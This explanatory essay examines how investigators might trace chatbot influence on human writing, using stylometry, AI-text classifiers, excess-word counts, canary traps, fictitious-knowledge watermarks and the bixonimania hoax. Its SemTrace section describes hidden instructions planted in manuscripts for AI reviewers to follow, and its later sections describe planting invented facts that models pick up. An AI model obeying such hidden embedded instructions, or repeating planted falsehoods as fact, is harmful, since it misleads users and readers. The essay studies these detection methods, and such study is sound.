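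OpenAI's February 2026 threat report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports on such work, and investigators found online activity that fitted the descriptions. The log helped connect a campaign with a person even though ChatGPT had declined to plan it. An investigator who saw only that the posts matched a conversation in the log might have concluded that the ideas came from the AI.

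These investigations avoid most of the problems with chance matches because they work in the opposite direction from the newspaper's search. The investigators start with accounts they already suspect, so they compare perhaps a few thousand outputs, instead of billions, with public posts. They can also use the timing of the posts and what the users wrote in their prompts. In the 2025 case, they were looking for text that the operators had generated to post. Neither investigation traced an idea through people who had retold it in their own words.

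An investigator who started from the resident's account could probably use the same method to connect her conversation with the car-park letter in the newspaper. But she has done nothing to make a provider suspicious, and her friend's letter doesn't name her, so nobody would know to start with her account.

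## Can writing style show that an idea came from an AI?

The newspaper can study the friend's style without a provider's help. Stylometry, which infers who or what wrote a text from measurable habits of language, needs only the text and some samples for comparison. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace applied it to the Federalist Papers, eighteenth-century political essays, some of which both Alexander Hamilton and James Madison claimed to have written. As *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) recounts, they established that very common grammatical words identify a writer largely regardless of topic.

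Function words are words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) explains that they may reveal little about a document's subject but can capture how a writer habitually builds sentences and links clauses. This makes them good for identifying authors but an awkward starting point for tracing ideas, because the method works best when it ignores what the text is about.

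### How stylometry works

Burrows' Delta, a standard method since 2002, takes five steps:

1. Choose the features. Delta uses the most frequent words in a collection of texts, while other methods use short runs of letters or patterns of syntax. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) leaves out pronouns and any word missing from too many of the texts, since a word like that may belong to one subject or one book.
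2. Build a profile of each candidate author from the share of their words that each feature makes up.
3. Put all the features on the same scale, so that "the" doesn't swamp the rarer words.
4. Measure the distance between the questioned text and each profile, and pick the nearest.
5. Repeat this with texts by known authors and report how often the method picks the wrong one.

The distance is an average over the $M$ chosen words:

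$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|z_i(\text{text}) - z_i(\text{candidate})\right|, \qquad z_i = \frac{f_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is how often word $i$ occurs in a text or profile, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that frequency across the collection.

Suppose "the" makes up 5% of an average text, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The friend's passage has 38 words and one "the", or 2.6%, which gives a $z$ of about −4.7. If she had used "the" once more in place of another word, $z$ would be about +0.5. In a passage this short, the result depends more on chance than on writing habits.

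*Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* cites a 2009 survey that considered the problem broadly solved for a fixed list of candidates with plenty of text each. Very short texts, unfamiliar genres and open lists of candidates were harder, and the letter combines all three. The open list matters most here because Delta always picks the nearest candidate. If an investigator compares the letter with only five chatbots, Delta will pick one of them as the author.

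### Which model wrote it?

Language models have strong, distinctive writing habits. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots, trained a classifier on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. After the researchers shuffled the words in every answer, a classifier was still right 88.9% of the time, so most of the evidence was in the choice of words. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "such as", and Claude often used "according to". When the researchers replaced every piece of text with "xxx" and left only the headings, lists and bold type, a classifier was right 73.1% of the time.

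Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, ran a similar test with seven models that wrote about financial risk. In both studies, AI systems also rewrote the texts, with very different results.

| Version of the text | Right model named, five chatbots (Sun and colleagues) | Right model named, seven models (Armstrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | not tested |
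| Translated and translated back | not tested | 96.7% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 53.1% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% | not tested |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | not tested | 29.0% |
| Guessing | 20% | 14% |

The gap on paraphrases is probably due mainly to training. Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text, whereas Armstrong's was trained only on originals. When Armstrong added examples of the rewriting to the training, another classifier got more than 99% right. So machine paraphrase leaves plenty of evidence about which model wrote the original, but a classifier has to learn to recognize that evidence after that kind of paraphrase.

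Someone tracing a retold idea would therefore want thousands of retellings by people, each based on an answer from a known chatbot. Neither study had any, and human retellings would vary much more than the output of a single rewriting program.

Armstrong also let a classifier decline to name a source when it was unsure. The classifier named a single wrong model in only 0.3% of cases when the text was paraphrased, but in 41% of cases when it was rewritten in the style of company filings. For the worst-affected model, the figure was 86%. A classifier can also name the wrong model when the true source isn't on its list. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without any answers from Grok, and it attributed 82.8% of the Grok answers it was later shown to ChatGPT.

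Telling AI text from human text was much easier in Armstrong's study, and the classifier still did it almost perfectly after every kind of rewriting. However, the AI texts were summaries and the human texts were paragraphs from company reports, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell summaries from extracts.

### Counting excess words

A count of suspicious words that would be hopeless for one letter can work for a million texts. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed their method from studies of the pandemic, which compared the number of deaths with the number that earlier years would have led people to expect. They took 15.1 million abstracts of biomedical papers from 2010 to 2024 and calculated what share of each year's abstracts contained each word. By extending the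 trend from 2021 and 2022, they estimated the share $q$ to expect in 2024, and compared it with the actual share $p$:

$$\delta = p - q, \qquad r = \frac{p}{q}$$

The ratio $r$ is useful for finding rare words, and the gap $\delta$ for finding common ones. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" was already common, but the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If AI use alone explains that gap, at least 5.2% of the abstracts were written or edited with a language model.

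Groups of words give a higher minimum than single words because an abstract counts if it contains any word in the group. Ten common words, including "crucial", "notably" and "insights", gave 13.4%, and a separate group of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%. Kobak and colleagues conclude that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts were processed with a language model.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improve the estimate by allowing for texts that would have contained the word anyway. With $\beta$ as the share of texts that an AI helped to write,

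$$\beta \geq \frac{p - q}{1 - q}$$

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts in Holzwarth and colleagues' collection contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. Only the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word could have gained it, so the 17-point gap implies that at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, of abstracts show signs of AI-assisted writing or editing. Using a well-chosen group of words and whole papers instead of abstracts, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of that month's papers show such signs.

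That figure doesn't mean that 89% of the papers contain an AI's ideas. During the pandemic, the excess words were nearly all content words, such as "respiratory". In 2024 they were nearly all style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. The differences between countries also point to editing. For 2025, the estimate is 28% for papers from the UK and 85% for papers from South Korea. That gap seems much more likely to come from South Korean researchers wanting help with their English than from their getting three times as many of their ideas from chatbots as UK researchers do.

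The method can't identify individual AI-assisted abstracts. It also can't distinguish a researcher who had ChatGPT edit her abstract from one who has read so much AI prose that she now writes "crucial" on her own. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) explicitly assumes that any increase in such a term is due to authors' use of AI. Kobak et al. and Holzwarth et al. both expect borrowed vocabulary to have a smaller and slower effect than direct editing, but they can't measure that effect from written papers.

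### AI words in unscripted speech

People can't paste a chatbot's sentences into spontaneous conversation, so speech is a better place than writing to look for words they have picked up from AI. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected transcripts totaling 22.07 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts. Most of the podcasts were about science and technology, and their speakers were likely to have read AI-written text. About half the words were from before 2022 and half from 2023 to 2025, and each podcast contributed the same number of episodes to both periods. They left out 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

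The researchers started with 34 words that earlier work had linked to AI, counting "delves" and "delved" as "delve" and separating nouns from verbs. Only 20 of the words occurred in the podcasts. For comparison, they counted 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve".

Fourteen of the 20 words became more common and six became less so. The weighted average change on a logarithmic scale was 0.210, which is statistically significant, and the same measure for the synonyms was 0.033, which is not. In the rates per million words that the paper lists, the average rise for the AI-associated words works out at roughly 16%. A few of them moved much further:

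| Word | Uses per million words before 2022 | Uses per million words after 2022 | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.47 | 3.53 | +141% | yes |
| boast | 0.82 | 1.98 | +140% | yes |
| strategically | 1.74 | 3.27 | +88% | yes |
| delve | 2.93 | 4.30 | +47% | no |
| align | 18.77 | 25.64 | +37% | yes |
| significant | 39.74 | 46.63 | +17% | yes |
| realm | 22.25 | 18.33 | −18% | yes |
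| crucial | 19.05 | 14.37 | −25% | yes |

Many of these words are rare, so a few talkative guests could affect the counts. "Surpass", for example, rose from about 16 uses to about 41. The mix of podcasts also changed. Lex Fridman's show supplied about 21% of the earlier material and 31% of the later material, because its later episodes contained far more words. "Align" may have become more common because people were discussing how to align AI systems with human values. "Realm", which other researchers have treated as a typical AI word, became less common.

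Anderson and colleagues consider AI influence plausible but don't claim to have shown it. Nobody can observe how people would have talked if ChatGPT had never existed. Some of the words were already becoming more popular before its release, so the models may have picked up an existing trend and at most accelerated it.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, first found a rise in AI-associated words in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found a similar result in about 1,000 talks at machine-learning conferences. But academics often read from a script, which a chatbot may have helped to write. The current version of Yakura and colleagues' study, which runs to April 2026, therefore relies on 824,634 podcast episodes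 that a classifier judged to be spontaneous.

They estimate that "delve" was 44% more common in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release than it would otherwise have been. This is close to the 47% rise that Anderson and colleagues found, but their data had only about 80 uses of the word, too few to distinguish the rise from chance. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, though the evidence was clear for only 13 of them.

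Yakura and colleagues also tested whether the increase continued an earlier trend. They repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release and found almost no acceleration after any of them. Written papers show a similar break. Gray (2024), in *ChatGPT "contamination"*, counted papers containing at least one of four words, including "intricate" and "meticulous". The number of such papers rose by more than 80% in 2023; the largest change in any previous year had been 6.6%. An existing trend may explain part of the rise, but not a jump this sudden.

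Even so, most of the change in papers probably comes from AI editing, not from people's own vocabulary. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that forms of "underscore" appeared in 3.6% of open-access biomedical papers in 2022 and in about 20% in 2024. But "underscore" became less common in the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for various things, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23%, and only 15 players had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. So people can pick up a chatbot's words within minutes without realizing it and without learning a new idea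 from it.

### When style and idea come apart

The friend's letter contains a chatbot's argument but hardly any of its wording. The opposite case is at least as common. Suppose a retired engineer who has been complaining about car parks since 1998 writes an angry letter about the new one and asks a chatbot to tidy it up. The result begins, "It is crucial to recognize the significant implications of this proposal." A good detector would flag his letter but not the friend's. It would be right about the wording of both letters, but its results would be misleading as evidence of where the ideas came from. A more accurate detector would have the same problem, because it would still be judging only the wording.

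A chatbot that polishes an argument may also change it, which complicates the engineer's case. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all from 2021, with the students' own revisions. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, and in similar directions, even when told only to correct the grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". After a grammar edit by Claude Haiku, the essay said that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is nearly the reverse.

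The same team had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a chatbot. Heavy users were much more likely to take a neutral position. But they chose how much to use it, and people with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write the essay.

So if the engineer's letter has an AI's style, the AI may also have softened his argument or added a point. Comparing the letter with his first draft would show whether it did, which the style alone would not.

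### Is structure somewhere in between?

A defender of stylometry could reply that this division between wording and idea is too simple, because a writer also chooses which points to make, how to order them and what to compare them to. If chatbots have habits in these choices too, some of those habits might survive when all the words change.

Some evidence suggests that content can reveal an AI source even after the wording has changed. When a model condensed the chatbots' answers to a single paragraph, Sun and colleagues' classifier still named the right chatbot 58.1% of the time. They attribute this to differences in content, since ChatGPT tends to go into detail while Claude keeps to the main points. IdeaLens, the classifier trained on outlines, flagged most of the stories that people had written from an AI's plot. In their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human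 Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that models push people towards the same perspectives and ways of reasoning as well as the same style.

But neither test involved retelling from memory. People leave out most of the detail when they retell an idea that way, so a listener is unlikely to be able to tell whether it came from a thorough chatbot or a brief one.

The order of the points is better evidence, but still weak. The friend's letter has the claim about traffic, then the figure, then the pigeons, just as the chatbot's answer did. Three points can come in six orders, so if retellers always kept the original order and everybody else chose one at random, a match would be six times as likely from a reteller as from a stranger. But most people would put the main claim first, and if everyone did, only two orders would remain and a match would be at most twice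 as likely from a reteller. Retellers also reorder points, which lowers the ratio further.

A comparison that the chatbot uses often could be much better evidence. To check how often it does, an investigator could ask the chatbot about car parks several hundred times and count how often it mentions birds. If birds appear in a third of the answers and in no letters from before ChatGPT, the chatbot has a recognizable habit that people can pass on in their own words. If they appear in only one answer, the comparison isn't evidence of the chatbot's style, though it may still be useful as a rare detail, as a planted detail would be.

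Structure lies between style and content, but the parts of it most likely to survive retelling are the ones closest to content. An investigator who relies on those parts is no longer doing stylometry and has to ask how likely somebody else was to think of the same thing.

### One letter, or a hundred thousand

We can conclude almost nothing from the style of the car-park letter. The passage is too short to compare reliably with any profile, and it has no obvious AI vocabulary. Even the word "crucial" would be poor evidence, because people used it long before ChatGPT and may now have picked it up from each other. With several pages of her writing and some of her older letters, an investigator might be able to tell whether a chatbot had drafted or edited the text, but that wouldn't show where she got the argument.

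A large collection of letters can support a firmer conclusion about wording. In an invented example, 4% of this year's 100,000 parking letters would be expected, based on earlier years, to contain at least one word from a list of words that AI systems often use, but 10% do. By Holzwarth and colleagues' formula, at least 0.06/0.96, or about 6%, of the letters were written with help from an AI, provided that people haven't started using the words by themselves. If they have, the 6% also includes letters from people who merely picked up the vocabulary.

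The list of words also needs regular updating. By the end of Yakura and colleagues' data, "delve" had fallen to 15% below its expected level in the science and technology podcasts. The drop came after people began to recognize it as an AI word and OpenAI's newer models used it less. An investigator who relied on "delve" today could conclude that AI influence had disappeared.

A researcher could compare how often AI words appear in letters for and against new car parks. If the words are equally common on both sides, chatbots have probably helped both sides with their prose. If they are more common in the opponents' letters, chatbots may have supplied the opponents' arguments, or opponents may just be more likely to use chatbots for letters they would have written anyway. Counting words can't distinguish between these two explanations.

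## Can planted details show where an AI's answers have spread?

Someone who controls a text can plant a canary, a detail that hardly anyone else would come up with, and see whether it turns up elsewhere. A canary can be part of the text's content as well as its wording, so it may survive when people retell the text in their own words.

### One version for each recipient

The classic use of canaries is to catch leakers. In a canary trap, every suspect gets a slightly different version of a secret document, and the version that leaks points to whoever had it. The name comes from Tom Clancy's 1987 novel *Patriot Games*, whose hero writes each summary paragraph of a report in six versions. Four such paragraphs can form $6^4 = 1{,}296$ different reports, more than enough for the story's 96 copies. He also makes the paragraphs lurid so that reporters will quote them word for word. The trap fails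 if they don't, so it would be useless for tracing an argument that someone retells in their own words.

If the versions differ in their facts, a retelling can be traced even if it quotes nothing exactly. In 2019, Coleen Rooney, the wife of the footballer Wayne Rooney, wanted to know who was passing her private Instagram posts to the *Sun*, so she posted invented stories that only one account could see. When the details appeared in the press, she could say which account they had come from, however the journalists had worded them.

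Elections Alberta, which runs the Canadian province's elections, adds fake names to every copy of the voter list it gives out. In April 2026, its investigators searched a separatist group's online database and matched the fake names in it to a copy the Republican Party of Alberta had received in 2025. That identified the copy, but Global News reported that the agency's lawyer told a judge the agency didn't know how the list had changed hands. Someone might have picked it up off a desk, for example.

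According to Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026), staff will also look for the fake names in incoming petitions, which are one step further from the source. This is an easier case than the car-park letter because people copy names from a list rather than retell them.

Map-makers have set similar traps for about a century by adding streets and villages that don't exist. In the 1920s, Otto Lindberg and Ernest Alpers of the map company General Drafting rearranged their initials into "Agloe" and put a hamlet of that name at a dirt-road junction in New York State. The name later appeared on a map by a rival, Rand McNally. By one cartographer's account, Rand McNally replied that county records listed a business called Agloe. An Agloe Lodge did stand nearby, and it had presumably taken its name from General Drafting's map. If Rand McNally's story was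 true, the name still came from General Drafting, but Rand McNally got it from county records rather than by copying the map. Similarly, the friend who wrote to the newspaper got the chatbot's comparison without seeing its answer.

### Twelve choices between true facts

The most developed system of this kind for AI text, SemTrace, uses true details. A conference that sends a manuscript to a reviewer can't see whether the reviewer gives the file to a chatbot and submits the output. *SEMTRACE* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking the manuscript so that an AI-written review will reveal which copy the AI read. Earlier methods had the AI use particular phrases or begin its sentences with particular letters, which rewording can remove. SemTrace instead controls which facts the review mentions.

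It prepares a manuscript in five steps:

1. A language model lists short factual claims from the paper, each with a supporting quotation. A second program, called a natural language inference model, estimates whether one statement follows from another, and SemTrace drops any claim that doesn't follow from the paper. It also drops near-duplicates and facts likely to sway a reviewer's verdict.
2. The language model writes eight reviews of the unmarked paper. SemTrace uses them to estimate each fact's natural mention rate, which is how often the fact appears in texts by writers who never met the marked source.
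3. SemTrace picks 24 facts, favouring those that are well supported, important and rarely mentioned, and arranges them in 12 pairs.
4. A secret code of six zeros and six ones selects one fact from each pair.
5. The marked copy gets a hidden instruction, which software can read but a person looking at the page doesn't see. It asks an AI reviewer to work the 12 selected facts into its review without changing its judgment of the paper.

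If $m$ of the eight reviews mention a fact, its estimated natural mention rate is

$$r = \frac{m + 1}{8 + 2}$$

A fact that appears in none of the eight reviews gets 0.1, and one that appears in all eight gets 0.9. The added numbers keep the estimate above zero, which is sensible because a fact missing from these reviews could still appear in others. Eight reviews are also too few to reliably distinguish a fact that one review in ten would mention from one that only one in a thousand would.

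To test a review, the inference model goes through it two sentences at a time and checks whether either fact in each pair follows from them. "The team trained on 10,000 images" and "they used ten thousand pictures for training" should get the same result. Each pair then yields a 0, a 1 or a blank. It yields a blank if the review supports neither fact, clearly supports both, or supports them about equally. If at least eight of the 12 positions are filled, the score is

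$$S = M - U$$

where $M$ is the number of filled positions that match the code and $U$ is the number that don't. A review with 11 filled positions and 10 matches scores 9. A review with fewer than eight filled positions automatically scores −13, which is lower than any other review can get.

### The results on reviews

Zhang and colleagues tested SemTrace on papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICML 2023 and ICLR 2024. They also had AI paraphrase the marked reviews in two ways. A neutral paraphrase kept the meaning and verdict but changed the wording and structure. For the other paraphrase, they warned the AI that the review might contain an unknown watermark.

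| Measure | ICML 2023 | ICLR 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked reviews detected, unchanged | 100% | 98% |
| Detected after neutral paraphrase | 68% | 92% |
| Detected after paraphrase with a warning | 98% | 94% |
| Filled positions out of 12, unmarked reviews | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Filled positions, marked and unchanged | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Filled positions, marked and neutrally paraphrased | 9.1 | 9.5 |

The threshold used for the unchanged and neutrally paraphrased reviews produced no false positives. But Zhang and colleagues set that threshold using the same reviews they reported on, which makes the result look better than it should. They call their results preliminary and don't say how many papers they used. Every detection rate is a multiple of 2%, which would fit ten papers with five marked reviews each. If that guess is right, they found no false positives among 50 unmarked reviews, and the actual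 false positive rate could still be almost 6%.

The secret code seems to have contributed surprisingly little to detection. On the ICML papers, marked reviews scored an average of 23.76 points more than unmarked ones. All the filled positions in the marked reviews matched the code, so their average score was the average number of filled positions, 10.76. The unmarked reviews therefore averaged exactly −13, which means none of them had eight filled positions. The detector could have worked without the code, by checking only whether a review mentioned enough of the unusual facts.

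The paraphrases also did damage by leaving facts out or blurring them. They hardly ever replaced one fact with the other in its pair, since at least 98% of the choices in the positions still filled matched the code. Reviews had an average of nine filled positions and needed at least eight, so some fell short. Oddly, the paraphrase with a warning did less damage than the neutral one. Zhang and colleagues caution against reading this as resistance to a knowledgeable attacker, because the paraphrasing model had neither the paper nor the code.

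One model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct, wrote all the reviews in a fixed layout. Four of the selected facts went into the summary's four sentences, and the others had assigned places among the paper's strengths and weaknesses. An ordinary chatbot answer has no assigned places for facts. An AI that ignored the hidden instruction would also leave no mark.

SemTrace traces a document into AI-written text, whereas the newspaper wants to trace an AI's answer into text a person wrote. A provider could adapt the method by having its chatbot choose between true details according to a secret key, without any hidden instruction in a document, but this is untested. Zhang and colleagues tested only machine paraphrase, not a person retelling a marked review from memory.

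### When only three choices survive

Suppose a provider tried this and built 12 either-or choices into a long answer about car parks. If a writer who had never met the answer happened to mention one fact from every pair, and chose between them as if by tossing a coin, the chance that $k$ choices would all match is

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ match}) = \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

For all 12 choices, that is one in 4,096. For three, it is one in eight.

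A retold text could realistically keep about three of the 12 details, since 23.5% of the details were left after three retellings in the telephone-game experiment with stories. SemTrace would give such a text the automatic −13 because it requires at least eight details. If each detail independently had a 23.5% chance of surviving, only about one retold text in 550 would keep eight or more.

The provider could lower the minimum to three, but a match would then be much weaker evidence. Among 1,000 unrelated letters that each mentioned one fact from each of the same three pairs, about 125 would match the code by chance. The provider could reduce these chance matches only by choosing facts that unrelated writers seldom mention, so the natural mention rate matters more for a short letter than the code does.

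In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 letters about parking contain an argument from the chatbot. Suppose that one in 1,000 unrelated letters mentions a certain detail, and that 30% of people keep it when they retell the chatbot's argument. Flagging every letter with that detail would catch about 100 unrelated letters and 30 that got it from the chatbot, so most of the flags would be wrong. Flagging only letters that contain two such details would reduce the expected numbers to 0.1 unrelated letters and nine from the chatbot. The flags would then be very reliable but would miss 91 of the 100 letters with the chatbot's argument. They would be less reliable if the two details tended to appear together in unrelated letters, for example because both came from the same well-known traffic study.

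An investigator could use letters from before ChatGPT to measure how often people mention the detail unprompted. SemTrace uses reviews written by an AI, which wouldn't work here because they don't show what people write unprompted.

People often forget rare details, though a comparison like the bird table may be both unusual and easy to remember. Instead of 12 forgettable choices between two facts, a provider could give its chatbot one choice among 64 equally good comparisons. One reader might get the pigeons and another a man who tries to get rid of wasps by opening a second jar of jam. If an unrelated writer picked one of the 64 at random, the pick would match the reader's version one time in 64, so a single surviving comparison would be as strong as evidence as six matching either-or choices. But unrelated writers don't pick at random, and people half remember comparisons too. SemTrace's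 tests don't show whether this would work.

### Invented facts and an invented disease

A made-up detail should have a natural mention rate close to zero. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025), Cui, Wei and colleagues use this to find out whether a developer has trained a model on someone's texts. The texts' owner adds passages describing a made-up thing and its properties, then later asks the model about it. This requires only ordinary access to the chatbot. The passages read like ordinary prose, so a filter that removes strange strings of characters is unlikely to catch them. Cui and colleagues found that models could still answer the questions after further training.

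*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes something similar with five types of canary. One is a plausible but distinctive claim, meant to survive paraphrasing because it doesn't depend on exact words. In 36,000 simulated trials, the method detected half the models trained on fully paraphrased canaries, with a false positive rate of about 5%. However, the simulations used random numbers in place of a model's responses, so the results largely reflect the simulations' assumptions.

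Both methods trace a text into a model, but an invented fact can travel further, as the fake disease bixonimania shows. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented it as an eyelid condition caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024, they began publishing blog posts and preprints (papers that haven't been peer reviewed) about it. The name they gave the lead author translates as "lying loser". One paper stated that it was entirely made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

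According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" by April 2024, and Google's Gemini gave blue light as its cause. The first blog post was so recent that at least some of the chatbots had probably found the disease on the web rather than learned it in training. Some of the answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, which easily gets a chatbot to discuss it, and others came from asking about symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies and reached bixonimania only after she had ruled those out.

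Researchers then cited the preprints too. A peer-reviewed paper described bixonimania as an emerging condition, and the journal retracted it in March 2026. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, attributes this to researchers relying on AI output. That may be what happened, but the news accounts support only the conclusion that the researchers hadn't read what they cited. They could have got the reference from a chatbot or found the preprint with an ordinary search.

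The name "bixonimania" is very good evidence that a text traces back to the team's own posts, because nobody else would have invented it. It is much weaker evidence that the text traces back to a chatbot, because anyone could have read those posts directly. To trace a chatbot's answers, the planted detail would have to appear in those answers and nowhere else.

### Canaries that nobody planted

Errors can be accidental canaries. "Vegetative electron microscopy" isn't a real technique, but the phrase has appeared in a number of scientific papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two articles from the 1950s. Digitization joined "vegetative" from one column of text to "electron microscopy" from another. They found that GPT-3 and some later models tended to complete a passage with the nonsense phrase, while older models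 didn't.

A paper that contains the phrase may therefore have had help from an AI, but the phrase may also come from a mistranslation. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. This is probably why the phrase appeared in papers by Iranian researchers several years before ChatGPT. Its natural mention rate is therefore very low but not zero, and it is higher among authors who translate from Persian.

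In one brainstorming study, participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and some of them could use ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) analysed the ideas and found that nine participants, all of whom had used ChatGPT, had submitted a toy called "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Nine people are very unlikely to come up with that name independently.

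The name points to ChatGPT but not to any particular conversation, since ChatGPT evidently suggested it to several people. The study therefore shows that a chatbot can produce a distinctive detail repeatedly. Because participants could copy the name from the screen, the study doesn't show whether anyone would remember it a week later.

If the chatbot made up the figure of 2.7 extra trips, that number is also an accidental canary, though the letter's "nearly three" is much less distinctive.

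### Planting falsehoods and choosing truths

Osmanovic Thunström says her team consulted doctors and patients to keep the experiment as harmless as possible, and any careful reader could have found the jokes in the papers. But a person with sore eyes who asked a chatbot for help wouldn't have seen the jokes, and might have believed the disease was real.

Planting false details in a chatbot's answers would be harder to defend than putting fake names on Alberta's voter list, which at worst send a campaigner to the wrong door. Chatbot users ask questions because they want to know the answer, and a canary works only if people believe it enough to repeat it, so a good trace would require misleading many people. The provider could send the resident a correction, but it has no way to reach her friend or the newspaper's readers.

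Choosing between true details avoids lying and seems clearly preferable for tracing, but it can still mislead. If a medicine has two serious side effects and a secret key determines which one the chatbot mentions, half the users will miss a warning they needed. In an argument about parking, a key that selected "it will help the shops" for some readers and "it will bring more traffic" for others could change how they vote. SemTrace excludes facts that would strongly affect a review's tone or rating, and a chatbot would need a similar rule for anything a user might act on.

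The secrecy is a separate objection. A conference can tell reviewers in advance that some manuscripts contain hidden marks and still keep the codes secret. A provider could announce that its chatbot varies minor details for tracing, though users might reasonably wonder which details the provider considers minor. Varying comparisons seems the easiest to defend, because replacing the pigeons with wasps changes no facts and doesn't weaken the argument.

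### Copying a canary on purpose

A canary also can't identify a source if everyone has the same one. In 2008, Elon Musk reportedly tried to catch leakers at Tesla by sending each employee a slightly different email. The company's top lawyer then forwarded his own version to the staff, which gave them all a safe copy to leak. Similarly, when a user posts a chatbot's answer online, thousands of people may repeat its details, and an investigator can no longer connect those details with one conversation.

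People who know about a canary can also misuse it. A supporter of the car park who learned that the bird table came from a chatbot could mention it in several fake letters against the plan, then accuse the opponents of getting their arguments from an AI. Someone who knew a fake name on Alberta's voter list could sign a petition with it to discredit the organizers. Elections Alberta plans to scrutinize a petition further if a fake name appears on it, which seems wiser than treating the name as proof.

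An investigator who makes an accusation therefore has to reveal the canary before anyone can check her evidence, but once she does, anyone can copy it. Weinberg proposes depositing a sealed record of the canaries before releasing the text. This would prove that the investigator hadn't picked a convenient detail afterwards, though it wouldn't stop somebody who had already discovered the canary from copying it.

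She can also disregard any text written after the canary became widely known. The journal *Nature* reported on bixonimania in April 2026, and the disease now has a Wikipedia page. A patient who mentions it today may have heard of it from a chatbot or read an article about chatbots treating the disease as real.

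## How can AI influence be told apart from people reaching the same idea on their own?

A planted detail can be traced because hardly anyone else would think of it, but most points that chatbots make are common ones, such as that car parks attract traffic. A letter that makes such a point may be a case of independent convergence, meaning that its writer reached the same idea as the AI without encountering its output.

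A chatbot's influence is harder to tell apart from independent thinking than the influence of most human sources. A language model learns from human writing to produce likely text, so the arguments it gives most readily tend to be the ones people have made most often. Researchers looking for an AI's influence on public argument are therefore looking largely for ideas that were already common.

### How alike are the answers?

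In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name an example from each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, eight times each. For trees, 95% of the answers were "oak", and for tools, 95% were "hammer". Psychologists had also tested 20 of the categories on people. In 18 of those, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's, and the models tended to leave out the answers people give second, such as "orange".

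Some of the models' most frequent answers are odd, however. When Parikh asked models for any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity", which is rare in ordinary English. An answer like this is better evidence of AI influence than "oak" because models give it often and people presumably don't.

Longer answers are harder to compare. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models wrote that time is a river.

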